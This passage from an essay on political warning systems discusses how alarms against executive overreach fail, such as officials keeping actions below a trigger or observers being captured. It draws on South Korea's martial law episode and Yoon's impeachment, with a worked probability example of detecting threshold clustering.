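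Defenders have some advantages. They can often use commercial products immediately, without the budgeting and security reviews a government needs. A single judge can sometimes block a measure that many agencies prepared. People within a president's government may also disagree, as Yoon and his officers did, though automation could reduce such disagreements.

The executive probably gains more from AI than the defenders do, unless the rules change. Giving a parliamentary committee the same logs and data as the ministry would narrow the information gap. It is harder to make the defenders as united as the executive, but a rule agreed beforehand leaves them less to agree on during the crisis.

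### How alarms fail

Even a well-designed alarm can stop working, and a government or its opponents may break it deliberately. Most failures leave some trace.

| Failure | How it shows | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Steps kept just below the trigger | Numbers cluster under the limit | Longer counting periods, random checks below the limit |
| Capture of the observer | Reports arrive late, or methods change after a new appointment | A second observer whom another party appoints |
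| Fatigue | Each alarm gets a slower response and fewer people attend the hearing | Fewer triggers, a published record of past errors |
| Partisan use | A party condemns in its rivals what it accepts from allies | The same written test for everyone |
| Pretext for a power grab | The person raising the alarm would gain power from the response | Responses that only pause or remove powers |

Clustering just below a threshold is fairly easy to test for. Suppose a law is triggered when a regulator freezes 50 accounts in a month, and the regulator's monthly total used to fall anywhere from 20 to 79 with equal probability. The chance of a total between 45 and 49 is then 1 in 12, and the chance of four such months in a row is about 1 in 21,000. The regulator might have an innocent reason for staying under the threshold, such as avoiding paperwork, so the pattern justifies an audit but not a conviction.

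Even an observer that no one has captured can fail if the law relies on the person attempting the takeover to alert it. South Korean law required Yoon to notify the Assembly of martial law without delay, and he didn't. This made little difference because he had announced it on television, but it would have mattered if the order had been secret.

When people stop responding to alarms, it is hard to tell whether they are showing fatigue or good judgement, because most alarms may be false even in a fairly accurate system. The people who dismissed the rumours about martial law had presumably heard many political rumours that came to nothing. Officials could publish what happened after each alarm so that the public can judge whether the system deserves its attention.

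South Korea may also be an example of partisan impeachment. The Constitutional Court said the 22 impeachment motions against Yoon's officials, some of which suspended their targets during the proceedings, raised concerns that the Assembly was using impeachment as a political tool. Since Yoon's removal, one party has controlled both the presidency and the Assembly, and Haggard asks whether it will use that power for retribution. A warning system that made suspension easier would need some protection against partisan use, such as requiring a few votes from the official's own side.

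Yoon presented martial law as a warning to the public, citing suspicions of election fraud and the opposition's conduct. The court replied that he could have used ordinary remedies, such as asking the Assembly to reconsider its laws, and that suspicions alone were not a crisis. Martial law would also have let him ban political activity and control the media. The Assembly's vote ended his emergency powers without giving its members new ones, so they would have gained little by raising a false alarm.
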